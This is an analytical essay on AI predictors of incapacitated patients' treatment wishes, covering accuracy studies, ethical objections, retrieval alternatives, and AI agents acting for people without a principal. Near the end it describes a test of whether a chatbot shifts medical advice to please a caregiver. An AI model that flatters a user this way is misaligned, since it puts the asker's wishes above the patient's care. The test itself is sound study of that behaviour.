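Georg Starke and colleagues built the first machine-learning predictor, which they describe in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). It was not a language model. They used survey data from 1,811 older people in Switzerland who had said whether they would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. One version used only demographics, a second used information likely to be in health records, and a third added personal values and attitudes. The researchers divided the respondents into five groups, trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested it on every group.

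All three versions beat the respondents' partners, and the best was right 70.6 percent of the time. According to Code & Cure's *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, a podcast about the study, about 800 respondents had partners who took part, and the partners were right about 58 percent of the time. Quite a few partners said they didn't know. If the comparison counted those answers as mistakes, it was a little unfair to them.

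Basic facts such as age and sex were the strongest predictors, ahead of the values that were meant to make the prediction personal. The survey question was also easier than those surrogates face. *I Wish I Knew* describes a Swiss questionnaire, probably the same one, that asked about resuscitation in the respondent's current state of health. A woman of seventy who wants resuscitation today may not want it after five years of dementia.

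In August 2026 another team reported a test with twelve patients and their surrogates. The AI predicted 81.7 percent of the patients' choices correctly, compared with 55.0 percent for the surrogates alone and 61.7 percent for the surrogates with the AI's help. Each percentage is consistent with 60 predictions, or five per patient.

In a Singapore study, *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026), 15 people aged 41 to 68 each trained an AI proxy based on GPT-4o by telling it their preferences. The proxy then decided about resuscitation in five situations, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives in dispute. The participants agreed with 86.7 percent of its decisions. They had just told it what they wanted, so this tests whether the system can follow instructions more than whether it can predict an unstated wish. Six of the 15 could not name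 anyone they would trust as a proxy, which may explain why some were open to the idea.

The table gives the approximate number of predictions behind each percentage. The margins are 95 percent intervals that treat every prediction as independent.

| Test | Right, out of total | Percent | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss model | 1,279 of 1,811 | 70.6 | ±2 |
| Swiss partners | 464 of 800 | 58 | ±3 |
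| August 2026, AI alone | 49 of 60 | 81.7 | ±10 |
| August 2026, surrogates alone | 33 of 60 | 55.0 | ±13 |
| August 2026, surrogates with AI | 37 of 60 | 61.7 | ±12 |
| Singapore proxy | 65 of 75 | 86.7 | ±8 |

The true margins of error in the small studies are wider, because one person's five answers are related. In the August study, a single unusual patient could move a score by more than eight points. The AI's lead of 16 predictions over the unaided surrogates is large enough to take seriously, but the surrogates' gain of four with its help could easily be due to chance.

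If the surrogates had copied the AI, they would have got 49 right. In at least twelve cases the AI was right and the surrogate using it was wrong. Advice only helps people who can tell when it is better than their own judgment, and a wife who feels sure she knows her husband has little reason to defer to a program. This pattern is common. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses came mostly from tasks where the AI was better than the people.

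### Objections and replies

All these tests compare predictions with what people say about imaginary situations. Nobody can check a prediction with a real patient who lacks capacity. *Should an AI copy of you help decide* describes a project at Harborview, a Seattle hospital that files many guardianship petitions, where the researcher can confirm a prediction only if the patient recovers enough to be asked. Patients who recover are a biased sample, and they may be glad of a treatment they would have refused beforehand.

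Earp and colleagues reply that the same problem affects every way of guessing a patient's wishes, so the fair test is to score all the methods on the same hypothetical questions. They also suggest studying people who are close to losing capacity, and asking them again if they recover. This is a good way to rank predictors, but it is less useful if the hypothetical questions leave out what matters in real treatment decisions. *Patient preference predictors revisited*, which discusses patients with severe brain injuries, criticizes existing models for ignoring the setting, the timing and the patient's relationships.

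According to the review, the predictor should identify the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, not the choice the patient would have made out of panic or a morbid fear of needles. But the proposed tests score a prediction as right when it matches what the person chose. If fear of needles led a patient to refuse an injection that fit their values, the tests would mark a predictor wrong for correctly predicting the injection.

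Before they built their own predictor, Starke and his co-author Ralf Jox argued that a language model cannot grasp the reasons behind a patient's preferences. The reply is that a family can respect a man's refusal of treatment in the event of a coma without knowing his reasons. That works as long as the situation is the one he had in mind. If he refused ventilators because his brother spent four months dying on one, he might well accept a ventilator for two days after an operation. Somebody who knew only about the refusal, and not the reason for it, would get this wrong. Reasons therefore matter most in cases nobody anticipated, which is also where a predictor would be most useful.

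To protect privacy, Earp and colleagues want people to choose in advance which data a predictor may use. If someone never chose, a surrogate could consent, or the developers could use only public material. The model could run on a hospital's own computers, so that no data leaves the building. These precautions are sensible, but Walter's messages also contain things his neighbour Ray told him in confidence, and Ray would have no say. Even when someone has consented to the use of their data, the data doesn't amount to a decision. The ethics committee of SIAARTI, the Italian society for intensive care, has warned that digital traces do not automatically count as an expressed wish, according to *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making*.

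A simpler alternative is to ask people what they want while they can still answer. One critic, Heidi Mertes, argues that advance directives would do the predictor's job more efficiently. According to the review, however, decades of campaigns have failed to get most people to write one, and there is evidence that planning in advance has done little to change the care people receive. Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style suggest combining the two by having the predictor draft a directive that the person then corrects and signs. This looks like the best use of the technology so far, because the signed directive is the person's own statement rather than a guess, and each correction shows where the predictor was wrong.

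Other critics worry that families may find a number on a screen hard to resist, and that a daughter who disagrees with it may feel she has to prove her case. Earp and colleagues would make the tool optional, treat its output as one piece of evidence and leave the decision with people. One of their anonymous reviewers thought that surrogates would still feel obliged to use the tool once hospitals had it. The surrogates in the August study erred in the opposite direction, but they were taking part in research, with no doctor waiting for an answer.

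The review also suggests that disagreement may help, since a daughter who has to explain why she rejects the prediction may notice that she is thinking of her own needs or of money. She may also know something that her mother never wrote down, and the predictor cannot show whether she disagrees for that reason or out of self-interest. Many patients would rather have their family decide, even against their own stated preference, and for them a more accurate prediction may not matter much.

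As supporters say, the case for using AI to predict a patient's wishes looks strongest when the patient has no surrogate. But these patients also have nobody who would notice an absurd prediction, and they may have left few emails to base one on.

### Quotations instead of predictions

Marchegiani argues that a personalised predictor is either unnecessary or unhelpful. If the patient's emails and messages contain clear evidence of what she wanted, the family can read it themselves. If they don't, the model will rely on patterns from the general text it learned first, while still sounding like the patient. It would then work like Rid and Wendler's model, but less transparently, because nobody can tell from the answer whether it came from the patient's own words.

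In one example, Alice is unconscious after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. For most of her life she belonged to a church that taught that withdrawing life support from paralysed people is a sin, and she often repeated this. Recently she had begun to doubt it, but told only a close friend. A model fine-tuned on her writing would probably reproduce the view that appears most often. It would also lack the dates and the names of the people she was writing to, which would help a reader see what had changed.

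Marchegiani proposes a search tool instead, the "patient preference retriever". It would find and quote relevant statements from Alice's messages, with the date, source and a link for each, under headings for and against treatment. Her family and doctors would interpret them. Marchegiani concedes that this is worse for privacy, because a relative might come across evidence of an affair, and suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could read the results first.

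Her dilemma leaves out many intermediate cases. A patient who never mentioned life support may have spent thirty years choosing the most aggressive treatment for every illness. That is evidence about the individual, and a model that has learned from many patients might interpret it better than a frightened relative could. Search also involves interpretation. In Marchegiani's sample results, the tool lists Alice's registration as an organ donor as a sign that she might refuse life support, and a remark about her faith as a sign that she might want it. Both inferences are shaky, but the family can see them and disagree, which they couldn't do if a fine-tuned model made the same inferences internally.

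### Predictors for best-interests decisions

Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, suggest using AI preference predictors first for patients whose wishes nobody can reconstruct. Doctors in intensive care often have to decide what is best for such patients, and they already rely on general ideas about what people want, so the objection that a predictor uses impersonal information is much weaker here. Weissglass and colleagues expect predictors to make these decisions more accurate, more consistent and quicker. Decisions about two similar patients might at least have the same starting point, whichever doctor was on duty.

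This avoids one objection, but what most people choose is only a rough guide to what is good for them. Healthy people also tend to rate life with a serious disability lower than disabled people do, so a model trained on healthy people's answers could recommend withdrawing treatment from a disabled patient who would have been content. For someone like Joseph Saikewicz, the survey respondents would be people who understand why chemotherapy hurts, and the Massachusetts judges rejected comparing him with such people.

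### AI agents without a principal

AI agents, which carry out tasks such as writing letters and filing forms with little supervision, could do more of a representative's work than predictors, which only advise. Legal scholars have begun to apply agency law to these systems, usually assuming that the agent works for someone who can tell it what to do.

Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) starts from familiar problems with human agents, who know more than their principals, have discretion and may not be loyal. The usual responses are incentives, monitoring and penalties, but Kolt doubts that these will work well on software that acts very quickly and in ways its users cannot follow. In *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), Mark Riedl and Deven Desai compare the alignment of AI systems with implied authority, the legal rule that lets an agent do what the principal would reasonably want without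 being told explicitly. They argue that computer scientists have thought hard about this but have neglected loyalty and the agent's dealings with third parties. Kolt also wants agents designed with other people's interests in mind. Both accounts, however, centre on a user who has goals, gives instructions and can object to the results.

The case of Leah, the invented twelve-year-old in foster care, illustrates the problem when there is no such user. Suppose a child-protection agency gives every foster child an AI advocate that tracks missed visits, collects school records and drafts a statement of the child's wishes for the judge. If the agency pays for the system, writes its instructions and can switch it off, then it is in the principal's position and Leah is a third party.

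For the system to represent her, a judge would have to approve it and say whether it should argue for her wishes or her interests. A lawyer independent of the agency would have to control its instructions and make sure the agency could not read what she typed about her mother's drinking. Someone would have to compare the system's submissions to the court with what she had typed. She would also need a way to get it replaced. A person or company would have to be liable for its mistakes, because the American Law Institute's Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, not as an agent in its own right.

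Because that takes so much human work, the software would save only part of the cost of a representative. The saving might still be worthwhile in states where thousands of foster children have no lawyer. An AI advocate for an elephant would need the same supervision, but the elephant could not read the draft and point out mistakes.

### Developers' rules and a caregiver's request

Developers' published rules may stop an AI system from lying to people like Leah, but they don't make it their advocate. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, recognises three kinds of principal: Anthropic itself, the businesses that build on Claude, and users. It tells Claude to keep caring about the wellbeing of other people in a conversation. For example, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation, but should not represent that side's interests.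 OpenAI's Model Spec similarly ranks the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users, and limits the harm they can direct at others.

The gap matters most when someone who already makes decisions for another person asks an AI for advice. When a son asks a chatbot about his mother's treatment, he is the user, although she is the patient. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) describes a test of whether the system changes its advice to please him. The medical facts stay the same while the caregiver asks neutrally, asks for the better option or asks for the worse one. Five personas vary how the caregiver talks to the system, and in some versions the patient asks instead of an adult child. If the advice changes when only the son's preference has changed, the system is putting his wishes ahead of his mother's care.

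### Proposals for children, animals and forests

Few people have proposed an AI representative for a child, an animal or a piece of nature, and even fewer trials have been published. In 2016 terra0, a group of artists in Berlin, proposed a forest that would own itself. Software would sell licences to cut some of the trees and use the money to buy the land from the group. Jonathan Ledgard, a former journalist, has proposed "interspecies money", in which a digital system would identify wild animals and pay people nearby for protecting them. Both schemes resemble a purpose trust with a program as trustee. Like a purpose trust, they need an enforcer, because those they serve cannot object to mismanagement. A forest, for example, cannot object if the program sells too many licences.

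AI that gathers evidence is more developed. PainChek, an Australian phone app for people who cannot describe their pain, such as those with advanced dementia, analyses a person's face and combines the result with a carer's checklist. It might have helped in the case of Claire Conroy, the New Jersey nursing-home resident whose doctors could not say whether she was in pain. But researchers validated the app against a scale that nurses fill in by watching the patient, so it may miss the same kinds of pain that nurses miss.
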